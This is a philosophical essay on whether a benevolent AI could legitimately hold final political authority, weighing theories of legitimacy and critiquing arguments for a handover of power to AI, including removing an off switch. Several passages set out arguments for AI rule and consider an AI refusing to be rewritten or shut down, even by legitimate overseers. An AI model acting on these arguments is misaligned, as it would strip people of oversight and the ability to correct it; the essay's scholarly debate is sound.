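Under this theory, the benevolent AI has the right to rule almost by definition, and people have no right to keep final authority if they would use it to make things worse. Raz might exempt choices that people ought to make for themselves. An instrumentalist can count the experience of self-government as one good result among others, but a large enough gain in health or safety would then outweigh it. Anna thinks this way about the off switch.

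Rost regards instrumentalism as the strongest case for AI government, but finds a regress in it. People who judge a ruler by results need an independent way to evaluate those results, which requires good measures. If the AI understands how the measures relate to the underlying values far better than anyone else does, people must rely on the AI to tell them whether the measures are good. For example, a ministry might count hospital visits as a sign of good health care, while only the AI could tell that people were going to hospital for the wrong reasons. This is a serious argument about any real superintelligence, but it doesn't apply to the benevolent AI case, in which people already know that the results are better.

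The most direct reply is that competence doesn't give anyone the right to command. David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". Simmons's distinction between the reasons for having a certain kind of government and a particular government's rights over people supports him, since an instrumentalist treats those reasons as enough to establish those rights.

### Public justification

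In Rost's summary, the American philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if its holders exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Reasonable citizens, roughly, are willing to live with others on fair terms despite deep disagreements about religion and morality. Rawls required neither everyone's actual consent nor the best results. Those who hold power must also be able to defend it with public reasons, which are reasons that every citizen can follow. A law closing shops on Sundays would fail this test if its only defence were a verse of scripture, but might pass if its defence were that workers need a shared day off.

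A benevolent AI might lack legitimacy because of the constitution that would put it in power. Rawls counted the right to vote and take part in politics among the constitutional essentials, and under a permanent AI ruler votes would no longer decide anything. Peter is a reasonable citizen who believes the inspectors' report and still refuses such a constitution. If his refusal is reasonable, Rawls's theory rules out permanent AI rule however well the AI governs. Anna could reply that she has a reasonable complaint too, because keeping the switch will predictably lead to deaths. A follower of Rawls would have to show that Anna could accept the switch as a fair compromise with people who disagree with her, but that Peter could not accept its removal as one. That is plausible, but hardly obvious if many people would die.

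An AI's reasoning might also undermine its legitimacy. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to see how a system reasons, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of its reasoning and still not follow it. COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was opaque because its maker kept its workings secret, a problem that disclosure could have solved. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, with warnings about the program's limits, but not to let the scores determine a sentence. Rost thinks a superintelligence would be incomprehensible, because an AI restricted to reasoning that humans can follow would lose the advantage that made people want it to govern.

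Rost's conclusion seems too strong, because people can often check a defence of a decision without following how anyone reached it. The tax AI might search through billions of possible tax schedules by methods that no economist understands, then recommend one on the ground that it raises the same revenue while leaving poorer households with more money. Citizens could debate that reason and test the forecast against later figures. The difficulty would come with decisions that had no honest defence simple enough to follow, which might include some of the most important ones, such as how to reorganise an economy.

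### Lazar on algorithmic power

The Australian philosopher Seth Lazar applies ideas about legitimacy to computer systems that already affect people's lives, which he calls "Automatic Authorities" in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*. His examples elsewhere include systems that allocate welfare, screen borrowers and remove social media posts. His fullest argument is in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022). Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Software concentrates this power. For example, the head of the company that made COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness.

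Lazar thinks that anyone who governs must justify what they do with power, how they use it and why they should be the ones to hold it. Good aims justify only what they do. To justify how they use power, they must stay within limits, follow public rules, treat like cases alike and face removal if they fail. To justify holding it, they need a right to exercise it, which Lazar assumes must come from democratic authorisation. He rejects the view that competence is enough, citing Arneson as a defender of it.

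Authorisation also has to be public. Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret computer system to choose a hundred residents at random as litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. The next day one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. Nobody can tell whether the constable is genuine, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give anyone authority. Citizens must also be able to judge whether they still wish to authorise a ruler, since they can withdraw authorisation as a person can withdraw consent.

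These conditions would apply to Marta's tax authority. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits. A class action revealed that the system averaged their incomes, which the government had no right to do. Marta needs enough explanation to detect that sort of error, but she doesn't need to understand the model in technical detail, because Lazar asks only that a reasonably competent citizen be able to tell whether officials are using power properly.

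An AI that chooses what taxes are for faces a harder objection. Lazar describes a person who makes every decision by horoscope and, by luck, does very well. He thinks this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Similarly, a people that followed an inscrutable AI's budget would govern itself less, even if every item were wise.

One might object that patients sensibly choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that clinical trials can test a treatment, and that patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, who share their interest in recovery. Governments often lack these advantages. The benevolent AI in the thought experiment would have the shared interests and the trust, so this part of his reply is much weaker there. He also argues, without relying on either, that you have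 good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator "just because he's a dictator". His grounds are equality between citizens and collective self-determination, which he thinks democratic institutions partly constitute.

Lazar allows that a good enough end could outweigh these values and make undemocratic power permissible, although the objection to it would leave a "moral residue". Peter would say the same of an unstoppable AI that averted a catastrophe.

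The table gives each theory's verdict on the benevolent AI case.

| Theory | What gives a ruler the right to rule | What the benevolent AI may do | Does it exclude permanent AI rule in principle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual consent (Locke, Simmons) | Each subject's free and informed consent to an acceptable kind of rule | Rule those who have consented, and nobody else | No, unless there are powers that nobody can sign away |
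| Service conception (Raz) | Subjects follow their own reasons better by obeying, on matters where deciding for themselves doesn't count for more | Set tax bills, and perhaps choose what taxes are for | Only if the independence condition covers who has the last word |
| Instrumentalism (Arneson) | Better results than any feasible alternative | Rule on every matter where it does better | No |
| Public justification (Rawls) | A constitution that all reasonable citizens can endorse, and reasons they can follow | Govern where it can give such reasons | Yes, if citizens' final say is a constitutional essential |
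| Democratic authorisation (Lazar) | A public mandate that citizens can check and withdraw | Govern within such a mandate | Yes, though a great enough good might still make it permissible |

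## The case for handing authority to a well-aligned AI

Someone who judges rulers by their results would let a benevolent AI govern, but still has to say how much better the results would be. In June 2026 Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, tried to do so in an essay he wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought. A reader could accept either his case for a handover or the idea that the AIs in charge should keep revising their values without accepting the other. Adelstein fears some kinds of handover, especially one to AIs that only maximise profit.

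### Virtue, competence and speed

Adelstein expects AIs to become more virtuous than people because evolution shaped humans without regard to morality, while engineers can build AIs with moral aims in mind. He sees no obvious limit to how honest or compassionate an AI could be. He thinks AI models already answer high-stakes questions more reasonably than most people do, and that if Claude were coherent enough to be president, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. Reasonable answers are fairly weak evidence of virtue, though, because a model can give a fair-minded answer about a war without facing the threats and temptations that a president does.

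He also expects AIs to be faster and more competent than humans. A civilisation with superintelligence might have to divide the resources of space without wasting them in a race, and stop small groups from using new technology to destroy everyone else. It might have to settle some of these questions faster than any human institution can act.

People could get much of this benefit by taking the AI's advice but making the final decisions themselves. Adelstein favors this arrangement for a while, and notes that a human and a chess program together could once beat a stronger program. But he thinks human involvement would stop helping once the AI was far ahead. A beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves would make Carlsen play worse. The bill to remove the off switch rested on the same reasoning.

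Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, though, and anyone can see who has won. A cabinet that vetoes a plan to close village schools may want something different from what the AI recommends. Adelstein can reply that the AI is also the better judge of what is worth wanting, but his case then depends on the AI's moral judgement as well as its skill.

His other argument against the veto is harder to answer. People tend to correct the moral errors they don't mind correcting, so the errors that remain are the ones they most want to keep. An AI that could only advise would therefore have the least influence where it could do the most good. A slaveholding parliament with a wise AI adviser might have followed its advice on canals and ignored its advice on slavery. Adelstein's own example is the suffering of wild animals. Most people have never thought about it, and he expects they would go on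 ignoring it whatever an AI told them.

### What the future might be worth

Adelstein compares three futures. In an optimal world, whoever is in charge uses resources according to the right values. In a compromise world, they follow a compromise among reasonable moral theories. In an unguided world, nobody tries to do either, and the future is run much as the present is. He expects a good handover to lead to the optimal world if there are moral facts and to the compromise world if there are none. He expects the unguided world if people keep control.

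He guesses that the compromise world would have less than 10% of the value of the optimal one, and the unguided world less than 10% of the value of the compromise. He gives no calculation for either figure. But if the optimal world is worth 100, the unguided world is worth less than 1, and even a handover with a 2% chance of reaching the optimal world would be better on average than human control, if its failures were worth nothing. If a failure could be as bad as the optimal world is good, success would have to be more likely than such a failure, though a margin of one percentage point would be enough.

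Population ethics, the study of how to value lives that might or might not exist, shows why he thinks the gaps are so large. According to totalism, a population's value is the sum of everyone's welfare. According to critical-level theories, an extra life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose one world has a billion people with a welfare of 100 each, and another has ten trillion people with a welfare of 1 each. Under totalism, the first world is worth 100 billion and the second 10 trillion, so the first has 1% of the second's value. Under a critical-level theory with a threshold of 5, the first is worth 95 billion and the second minus 40 trillion. Choosing the wrong theory could therefore lose nearly all the value at stake, and philosophers have not agreed on which is right.

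If there are no moral facts, Adelstein would have the AI act as a parliament of the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of people would become totalists, totalists would get half the seats. He admits that it isn't clear how well such a parliament would serve any one theory, but he expects it to do far better than people left to themselves.

### Does the case depend on a total view?

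The ratios depend heavily on counting people who don't exist yet. A totalist thinks a galaxy of happy digital minds would be vastly better than an empty one. Someone with a person-affecting view may see no loss in the empty galaxy, since nobody exists there to miss out. Adelstein answers in a footnote that many versions of this view still favour creating more happy people, as long as they are psychologically continuous with people who already exist. On other versions, he thinks, the two futures can't be ranked. But then the optimal world isn't a hundred times better than the unguided one, and this part of his case fails.

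Adelstein's argument about atrocities depends on much weaker assumptions, since people who don't mind an empty galaxy can still object to one full of suffering. He expects nearly all future minds to be digital and fears that humans would neglect them, as earlier societies neglected foreigners and slaves. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans. Adelstein warns against taking the number literally, but concludes that a handover would benefit at least billions of beings for each human it disenfranchised. He thinks that taking away one person's say would be worth it if it averted a war that would wipe out a continent. People who regard a say in government as a right may not accept this trade, and the argument from democratic self-government addresses whether they have good reason not to.

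Adelstein also proposes a deal that would reduce what humans give up. Humans would keep the solar system, and reflective AIs would decide how to use the rest of the universe, which most people care about much less. This resembles the divided galaxy that Bales imagined. The deal would leave people with authority over everything they now govern, but the AIs would have nearly all the resources, so people would probably keep the solar system only as long as the AIs honoured the deal.

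### Conditions for a handover

Adelstein sets six conditions that AIs should meet before they take over most critical decisions.

- People should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. It could come from consistently friendly behaviour in important situations where they could have misbehaved, or from research that reveals their motives directly.
- The AIs should be good at moral philosophy and interested in the truth, and should sometimes hold moral views that people don't. Surveys of professional philosophers and specially designed benchmarks could test this.
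- They should be willing to change their values in response to new evidence, so that they don't lock in whatever they happened to start with.
- Their preferences should be stable and change only for good reasons, which he thinks isn't true of current models.
- They should be intelligent enough for the decisions they take on, and should get most decisions only once they far surpass people.
- They should first have made good low-stakes decisions, for example in running a company, and then spent a period advising on high-stakes ones.

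He expects people to have a chance to apply these conditions even if AIs gain influence gradually, because at some point somebody would have to give the AIs control of the legal system.

Adelstein calls representative democracy a form of handoff, since citizens already give power to the people they elect. The comparison works well for the daily business of governing, which the principle of human final authority also allows an AI to do. It works less well for a permanent transfer, because voters can dismiss their representatives. Adelstein would like an early handover to be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. If that process worked, Peter could vote for the handover, and he and Adelstein would disagree only about whether to let it lapse.

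Adelstein's other comparison, with future generations, fits a permanent transfer better. Each generation gives up power to the next without being able to take it back, and few people would want to force their own values on their descendants. He argues that values will change whoever is in charge, and that preventing this would be as bad as if the ancient Egyptians had bound every later society to their values. He concludes that strange future values aren't a drawback specific to handover. But descendants who change their values do so for themselves, and they are members of the same people. Whether AIs could also be members is a separate question.

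He also replies to people who think a handover would wrong them by taking away their say. If it would, he argues, AIs that reasoned better about morality would notice and leave more decisions to people. That may well be true of the benevolent AI, but people would then have their say because the AI allowed it, so they would not have final authority.

### Alexander's five forms

Scott Alexander's *Against Against Handover* (October 2026) treats the state as a provider of services that may be automated like any others. In this view, citizens are like a water company's customers, who want clean water at a fair price and don't much mind who runs the pumps. The comparison is persuasive for jobs such as working out a tax bill. But a state also decides which services everyone must pay for, and a citizen who dislikes those decisions can't simply switch to another state.

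Alexander describes five forms of handover, which Parekh arranges on a scale that starts from human control today: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude" (also the name of Adelstein's AI president), "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". Under "God", a godlike AI would choose humanity's direction, leaving people with no final authority. Alexander would let this AI choose its own direction too, and suggests asking it to arrange things as it thinks best. Teslo believes that Alexander favours this form.

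Alexander's handoverists put human interests first, but this request may not. An AI that chose a direction for itself as well as for humanity would put people first only if its own values led it to. People would also need to be right about the AI before making the request, because it would be the last decision they made with any authority.

Some people dislike the proposal for reasons that have little to do with whether the AI is good. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) compares his reaction to the proposal with how he felt at a talk he had wanted to attend, when he saw that Claude had obviously written all the slides. The slides may have been good, but his complaint seems to be about people who stop doing things for themselves, so proof of the AI's benevolence wouldn't answer it.

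### Rule by the wise

Plato made a similar case for rule by philosophers in the *Republic*. He compared a city to a ship whose sailors quarrel over the helm and call the one person who has studied navigation a useless stargazer. His future rulers would train for decades, spend fifteen years in lesser public offices and take power at fifty. They would own no private wealth, so they would have no reason to plunder the city. Adelstein's trial period serves the same purpose as those fifteen years in office. One reader who commented on his essay in the Forethought newsletter had already written a thesis called "ASI as Philosopher Kings".

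The American philosopher Jason Brennan defended a more modest version in *Against Democracy* (2016). He supports epistocracy, a system that distributes political power partly according to knowledge. Citizens might have to pass a test to vote, or a council of experts might be able to veto laws. Brennan compares voters to a jury, because a defendant would have a just complaint if the jurors ignored the evidence or didn't understand it, and he thinks citizens have the same complaint against an ignorant electorate that makes laws for them. Adelstein similarly says that nobody would ask people who know nothing about cancer to choose which treatments to develop.

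David Estlund, who coined the word "epistocracy", set out the argument for it in *Democratic Authority* (2008) as three claims: political decisions can be better or worse by standards that don't depend on who makes them, some people know those standards better than others, and their knowledge justifies giving them authority over everyone else. He accepts the first two claims and denies the third: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a patient should have an operation without having any right to force it on her. Estlund thinks a ruler's authority needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably disagree about who is wise.

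Brennan replied that he doesn't need the third claim. He says only that incompetent people should not have power over others, a principle that gives nobody a right to rule. This reply gives the case for AI limited support, because a parliament could be competent and still worse than an AI, just as a jury can be competent even if a better one is available. Brennan's argument would rule out human government only for decisions so difficult or urgent that no group of humans could make them competently. Adelstein expects an intelligence explosion to bring such decisions.

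Estlund's objection also loses some of its force in the benevolent AI case. He worried that an educated elite might have biases that cancelled out its greater knowledge, and that people could reasonably reject any ranking of citizens by wisdom. An AI ruler wouldn't rank some citizens above others, and in the thought experiment everyone already knows that its judgement is better. Estlund himself thinks that the best procedure every reasonable person could accept should govern. An opponent of handover must therefore show, as Peter does, that people can reasonably reject AI rule without doubting the AI.

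A voluntary handover also avoids part of the objection. Estlund's question is a fair challenge to an AI that took power because it knew best. If people appointed the AI, its authority would come from the appointment, and its expertise would be their reason for choosing it. They would still have to explain how the appointment could bind people who wanted to end it.

### Can people recognise better moral judgement than their own?

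A weak chess player knows that Carlsen is better because Carlsen wins, but there is no comparable test of moral judgement. A reader of Adelstein's essay posted an AI-generated criticism of it on the Forethought page. The criticism's first objection was that people would need to know the right answers to check whether an AI had found them. Philosophers disagree about population ethics, for example, so they couldn't agree on whether an AI's answers were right.

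Philosophers could judge whether an AI's arguments are valid, whether it finds mistakes in theirs and whether it gives the same answer when a question is reworded. People could also train an AI on texts from before 1750 and see whether it came to condemn slavery. An AI that passed would have earned some trust. But these tests check its reasoning or its agreement with accepted answers, and Adelstein wants a handover mainly for the answers people don't accept.

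Another reader found a conflict between two of Adelstein's conditions. People are supposed to verify that the AI is aligned with them, but also to want an AI that sometimes reaches moral views they don't hold. Suppose a well-tested AI concludes that humans should remake most wild ecosystems to reduce animal suffering. People who reject this conclusion have no obvious way to tell whether it is a moral discovery or a sign that the AI's training went wrong. Adelstein would ask the AI whether its views are objectively true, but only after people had some assurance of its philosophical ability, so they could trust its answer only as far as they trusted that assurance.

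He also argues that people have reason to follow the conclusions they would reach if they knew more. If your drink is poisoned, you have reason not to drink it even if you don't know about the poison. The AI-written critique replies that learning about the poison doesn't change your aim, since you wanted to live all along, while moral reflection may change the aim itself. The comparison works for ecosystems only if people already care about wild animals without having noticed it.

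Adelstein's main answer to such doubts is that his claim is conditional. When a reader said that an AI with no body and no fear of extinction couldn't be trusted to value life, he replied that people should hand over authority only with guarantees of good moral reasoning, and promised a later piece on how to get them. He is optimistic that people will get them, and says that in 500 years they will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. Survival would show that the AIs weren't hostile, at least so far, but it wouldn't rule out an AI that was waiting for a better opportunity, or one whose values were slightly wrong in a way that mattered only once it was in charge.

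Ruth can accept the conditional claim and still vote against every actual handover. But Adelstein also thinks the possibility of a good handover is a reason to be wary of efforts to make it harder for AI to make governmental decisions, because they make a handover less likely. That advice would apply now, long before anyone had the guarantees.

### What if someone captures the AI?

People would have a strong incentive to seize control of an AI that governs everything. To guard against this, Adelstein proposes that an international project build the AIs that will rule, so that no single company or country shapes them, or that governments regulate who may build such systems, as they do with nuclear bombs. Adelstein also proposes that governments require the leading models from several companies to agree on a plan before it takes effect, while human and AI investigators check for collusion.

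A reader objected in the Forethought comments that these defences mostly concern how people build the AI, while the danger lasts as long as the AI does. Companies and states can rewrite an AI's whole character, which nobody can yet do to a human, and a small conspiracy might manipulate several models as easily as one. Adelstein replied that he supports handover only to smart, reflective and virtuous AIs. An AI under a giant corporation's influence presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and if a state built a virtuous one, he didn't see why its decisions would be bad. The reader answered that a company could build a virtuous AI to win people's trust and then change it after the handover, because the company would still have "the keys to their minds".

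The reader added that, given enough time, someone would almost certainly succeed in capturing the AI. If the chance of capture were one in a thousand each year, the chance of it happening at least once in a thousand years would be about 63%. That total could stay small if the AI kept getting better at protecting itself, so that the yearly risk kept falling. The risk to human governments also accumulates, but a coup in one country leaves the others standing, while someone who captured a single ruling AI would control everything at once.

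In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AIs reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The figure comes from gut estimates and a simple model, with a wide range. Most of the risk involves a head of government, either an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI or a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting without a government account for only about 8%, mainly because governments can see them becoming too powerful and stop them.

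If that is roughly right, Adelstein's defences rely on the institutions most likely to be the threat. An international project would be safer than a national one because its members could watch each other, but one of them might still take control of it.

But nonplus is estimating the danger from AIs that obey their controllers, which is also a danger of keeping humans in charge. Adelstein could argue that an AI that refused a would-be dictator's orders would protect people better than one that obeyed whoever controlled it. To protect them reliably, it would have to refuse anyone's attempt to rewrite it, even a legitimate parliament's, because a usurper who took over the parliament could otherwise rewrite it too. Engineers might reduce the problem by requiring many separate groups to approve any change to the AI, but this would make legitimate correction harder as well as capture.

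## The argument from democratic self-government

Much of the case for handing final authority to AI concerns whether AI would make better decisions than people. A democrat can concede that it would and still object that the decisions belong to the people who live under them. The argument has four steps.

1. A people has a claim to decide its common affairs.
2. The claim does not depend on the people deciding better than anyone else would.
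3. Rule by an AI that the people cannot overrule defeats the claim.
4. So even an AI that is wiser than the people may not have the last word.

The premises show that permanent AI rule would deny people something they have a claim to. This doesn't quite establish the conclusion, because such a claim can be outweighed when enough is at stake. The argument also needs the assumption that the AI's better decisions don't outweigh people's claim.

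### A right to act wrongly

Long before anyone could propose an AI ruler, the American political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Philosophy and Democracy* (1981) that the people's claim to govern themselves does not depend on their good judgement. He was criticising philosophers who believed they had found the right answers to political questions. Walzer grants that such answers may exist and asks what knowing them entitles a philosopher to do.

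Walzer answers that the people's claim to rule rests on who they are, regardless of what they know. Citizens have to obey the law, and it can bind them as free people only if they have made it themselves. Walzer takes this idea from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the eighteenth-century Genevan philosopher, and says he will trace its consequences without defending it. One consequence is that a democratic people has "a right to act wrongly", much as it has a right to act stupidly.

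The British philosopher Richard Wollheim had argued that this position is incoherent. Suppose a citizen concludes that the government ought to keep village schools open, and the majority votes to close them. As a committed democrat she now thinks that the government ought to close them, but she hasn't changed her mind about the schools, so she seems to believe that it ought to do both. Walzer replies that she should have concluded only that the people ought to choose to keep the schools. She can still believe that while accepting that the government should carry out the choice they made.

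Walzer imagines two buttons on his desk, each of which would enact a different policy. Being sure that one policy is right gives him a reason to argue for it in the assembly, but no right to press its button. He separates validation, which means showing that a policy is right, from authorization, which only citizens can give. An AI that governs would constantly be in the same position. It might be right about nearly every policy, but even a flawless proof would only validate its choice. Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss also implies that expertise alone doesn't confer authority, and Walzer adds that authority belongs to the citizens.

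Walzer offers two reasons why citizens might prefer their own institutions to better ones. They may value them because the institutions are theirs, as someone might prefer a worn, familiar possession to a more perfect new one. They may also value the bargaining and struggle that produced them. He says that if a dozen philosopher kings ruled a dozen countries, the countries would be identical except for adjustments to geography. An AI could avoid this uniformity by learning each country's traditions and governing Portugal differently from Japan, but it could not give the Portuguese the experience of having settled matters among themselves. The second reason therefore applies better to AI than the first.

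The right to act wrongly has limits. A people may redistribute its own income but not a neighbouring country's. It may not single out particular people for special treatment, give up its future right to decide, or take that right from some of its members. If Walzer is correct that no people can validly give up its future right to decide, that limit would rule out the bill to remove the off switch.

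### Christiano on public equality

Walzer only borrows Rousseau's idea, so someone who doubts it will want another reason to think that the people's claim to rule doesn't depend on their competence. The American philosopher Thomas Christiano offers one in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015). He starts from the facts that citizens disagree deeply about justice and that each of them judges it with biases that come from limited experience. The losers of a dispute about taxes will probably think the result unjust, but they can still see whether they had an equal say in it. Christiano's principle of public equality requires law and policy to treat people as equals in ways that they can recognize as equal treatment. He thinks that when people who disagree this much make binding decisions together, only democracy can meet this requirement.

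Arneson suggested that an autocrat who brought about just outcomes would satisfy public equality. Christiano replied that the people the autocrat excluded would know how biased everyone's judgement is, and so would have good reason to think their interests counted for less. He objects to extra votes for competent citizens on similar grounds, since people would disagree about the test of competence too.

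This reply is weaker against the benevolent AI for the same reason Estlund's objection was, since an AI ruler would exclude every citizen alike. Christiano could still say that citizens who all trust the AI's intentions may disagree about whether a cancer ward is worth more than an opera house. He holds that modern societies have no public standard of moral expertise, so nobody could show the losers that the AI had ranked these goods correctly. But if the thought experiment also includes such a standard, the disagreement he starts from disappears, and his reasoning no longer supports the argument.

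His support is much stronger outside the thought experiment. Real citizens would probably never agree on which AI had the right values, and those whose values were not chosen would be in the same position as the autocrat's excluded subjects.

Christiano thinks that without doing all the work of government, citizens can remain "in the driver's seat" if they choose society's aims, including how to trade one aim against another, and experts and officials pursue those aims faithfully. He once thought this was enough, but a critic, Professor Prijić-Samaržija, persuaded him that citizens also need reasonable confidence that the experts are doing their job, and some way to respond when they lose that confidence. They can have this without knowing what the experts know, because rival experts and parties have an incentive to expose each other's mistakes. An AI could take the experts' place in this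 scheme, but if every party, ministry and university relied on the same AI, no rival would be left to expose its mistakes.

### Landru

Joe Slater, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, applies the idea of authorization directly to AI in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (2025). Slater imagines a system called Landru that designs laws using data about the whole population. Its proposals are so much better than the politicians' own that the politicians adopt them. Eventually one politician departs from its advice, with bad results, and the public votes in a referendum to let Landru make all policy from then on.

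Landru keeps following people's wishes, and more closely than an elected government could, because it can respond to a change in opinion without waiting for an election. Slater concludes that if a system of government should be judged only by its results and how well it follows public opinion, people should choose Landru. But he thinks they would be giving something up, which he illustrates with an assistant who orders new furniture without asking. The employer could rightly feel wronged, even if she was about to order the same furniture. If she had told the assistant to decide such things, she would have no complaint, but she might still feel that something was missing because the decision wasn't hers.

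Slater thinks the missing element is autonomy. He draws on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who holds that an autonomous person decides what is valuable and lives by that decision in a way that makes them responsible for the shape of their life. A society needs to authorise certain important decisions for the same reason. Even if Landru perfectly predicted what the public would have authorised, the public would not be the author of the decision.

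Unlike Christiano's argument, this one still applies in the case of a benevolent AI, since it relies on neither bias nor disagreement. Its weak point is the step from one person to a people. Slater notes that we speak of groups as agents, as when we say that the United Kingdom voted the Conservatives out in 2024, and he assumes that the conditions for personal autonomy apply to groups too. But millions of people voted for the Conservatives that year, and they didn't choose the result the way the employer chooses a desk.

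One response is to accept a weaker form of collective authorship. Zhou argues that every person and every group is a coalition of competing wills, so humanity has no single will to outsource to a machine. If so, Landru's surveys can't uncover what the people want on many questions, because they have no collective preference until they have argued and voted. The decision they reach is a settlement among themselves, and it can be theirs even if some of them dislike it. This is less than the authorship a person has over her own life, but it may be enough for the argument.

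In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) argues that the most popular objections to rule by the competent don't apply to rule by an AI. He thinks the real flaw of AI rule is that it gives a people too little chance to build up a record of moral achievement. A parliament that abolishes slavery earns credit that it would not earn if an AI abolished slavery on its behalf. But the slaves would want whichever abolition came sooner, and a people can hardly ask its victims to wait so that it can earn the credit. Donahue's objection is more convincing when the people who learn from a mistake are also the people who suffer from it.

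### Subordinate to whom?

The American philosopher Niko Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, denies that the case for democracy is that it "realizes a kind of autonomy or self-government". He bases it on social equality instead. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that much political thought expresses a concern to avoid relations of inferiority, in which some people stand above others. Political rule threatens to create such relations because some people command and others obey. On this view, democracy keeps citizens from being subordinate to lawmakers by giving everyone an equal say over them.

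Kolodny objects to subordination to other individuals, specifically those "with whom one has a claim to stand as an equal" (quoted in Müller 2023, *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*). This theory may therefore not support an argument against AI rule, since an AI may not be such an individual.

Suppose that the AI is not a person. People have no claim to equal standing with a traffic light, and obeying one does not place them beneath anyone. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) see this as an advantage of machines. A police officer with wide discretion to search people stands above those he might search, and they may benefit from deferring to him. A red-light camera's decisions don't depend on mood or deference. In *Replies*, a response to critics, Kolodny himself mentions two remedies for social frameworks that rank people: giving everyone equal influence over the framework,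 or changing it so that nobody has greater power or authority under it than anyone else. Rule by a machine that no one controls looks rather like the second.

Müller objects that automation doesn't remove the people who deploy it. A government that replaces parole officers with software limits how officials can use their power over prisoners, but some people still have power over others. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) makes the same point about the norms that developers build into AI models. If those norms coerce users, the person or organisation that chose them is the primary coercer. Sparks and Jayaram accept that a bank's lending algorithm may merely encode the bankers' interests. They therefore want such systems to be adopted by the people's representatives, to let citizens contest the results, and to consider only factors that everyone can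 accept.

The objection is right about every AI in use today, since somebody can retrain or withdraw each one. It is weaker when nobody can change the AI. Its founders would have exercised enormous power in choosing its values, and the first generation to live under it could complain of that. A century later the founders would be dead, and no living person would rule through the AI. Kolodny's theory would then seem to give citizens no complaint about their ruler, because they would have no human superior.

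If the AI is a person, the complaint applies again, because citizens would live beneath another person who commanded them and whom they could not remove. But the AI could make the same complaint about human final authority. Voters who dismiss a president don't put her beneath them, since she still has the same vote as everyone else. An AI that had no vote, and that humans could overrule, retrain and shut down, would be beneath them. Equality between persons requires an equal say, which a permanent human veto would deny to the AI.

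Even if AIs were owed an equal say, it would be hard to arrange. *Artificial Persons* (2026) points out that "one person, one vote" assumes that persons are discrete and easy to count, and an AI might run as one copy today and a million tomorrow. Defenders of human final authority could avoid the problem by showing that AIs can't be members of the people even if they are persons, but they would need an argument that doesn't rely on equality.

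Kolodny's theory therefore gives little support to human final authority over an AI that no one controls, and it faces other objections unrelated to AI. *Democracy and Social Equality* argues that unequal political power is at best contingently linked to social inequality, so even human rulers need not make their subjects inferior. Sharp (2024), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, doubts that Kolodny's defence of representative democracy is decisive and thinks egalitarians should consider other ways to reduce the threat of hierarchy. Kolodny has himself challenged the republican idea that freedom is independence from anyone else's power, as Pettit (2026) reports in *Domination and Subordination*. Peter would do better to rely on Slater, who argues from what citizens lose when they stop deciding. They lose the same thing whether a person, a machine or nobody in particular decides instead.

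### Objections

Marta might ask what she would personally lose under an AI ruler. Her vote makes almost no difference now. If ten million other people vote and each is equally likely to choose either side, the chance that her vote breaks a tie is about 1 in 4,000. If each has a 51% chance of choosing one side, it falls below 1 in 10^800. Someone who values democracy only for her own influence on results would lose practically nothing.

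In this argument, however, the claim belongs to the people. Five and a half million of those voters acting together can remove a government, but all ten million could not remove an AI that nobody can overrule. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar writes that social equality requires an equal opportunity to shape the shared terms of life, even for people who never use it. Marta's vote also gives her that opportunity now, whether or not it breaks a tie, though many others have the same one.

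Another objection is that elected representatives already decide nearly everything. Walzer admits that people in a modern state exercise their authority so indirectly that giving much of it to judges might seem a minor matter to them. He thinks this would be unwise, partly because legislators who stop making decisions may lose the energy to reclaim that power, even if the law still lets them. Christiano answers that representatives increase everybody's power, because an assembly of all citizens that tried to settle every question itself would be too ineffective to control much. On this view, voters could have the same reason to appoint an AI.

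Another objection is that people could elect the AI. If they could also vote it out, the argument would not rule this out, since step 3 applies only to an AI that the people cannot overrule. Slater requires more. He considers a society that votes every fifty years on whether to keep Landru, and replies that a society is autonomous over time, so its people must have a say regularly and more than occasionally. Someone who turned 18 the year after one of those votes would be 67 at the next. He also requires an informed public, in which at least some people can understand why Landru prefers its policies and explain this to the rest. Under his conditions, voters could elect an AI that gave its reasons, but a people that re-elected an inscrutable one every four years would keep final legal authority while authorising very little of what it did.

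The most serious objection is that few would defend a people's right to act wrongly if leaving them the last word meant losing a hundred million lives in an epidemic. Walzer's view partly answers this, because the right he defends covers only a people's own affairs, and a parliament that let an epidemic spread to neighbouring countries would be acting wrongly in theirs. Christiano holds that a democratic decision loses its authority if it violates basic liberal or democratic rights, or denies people an economic minimum. He also thinks that the argument for democracy depends on people needing a state for urgent tasks such as basic security, so a democracy that could not keep its citizens alive would be in a poor position to insist on its rights.

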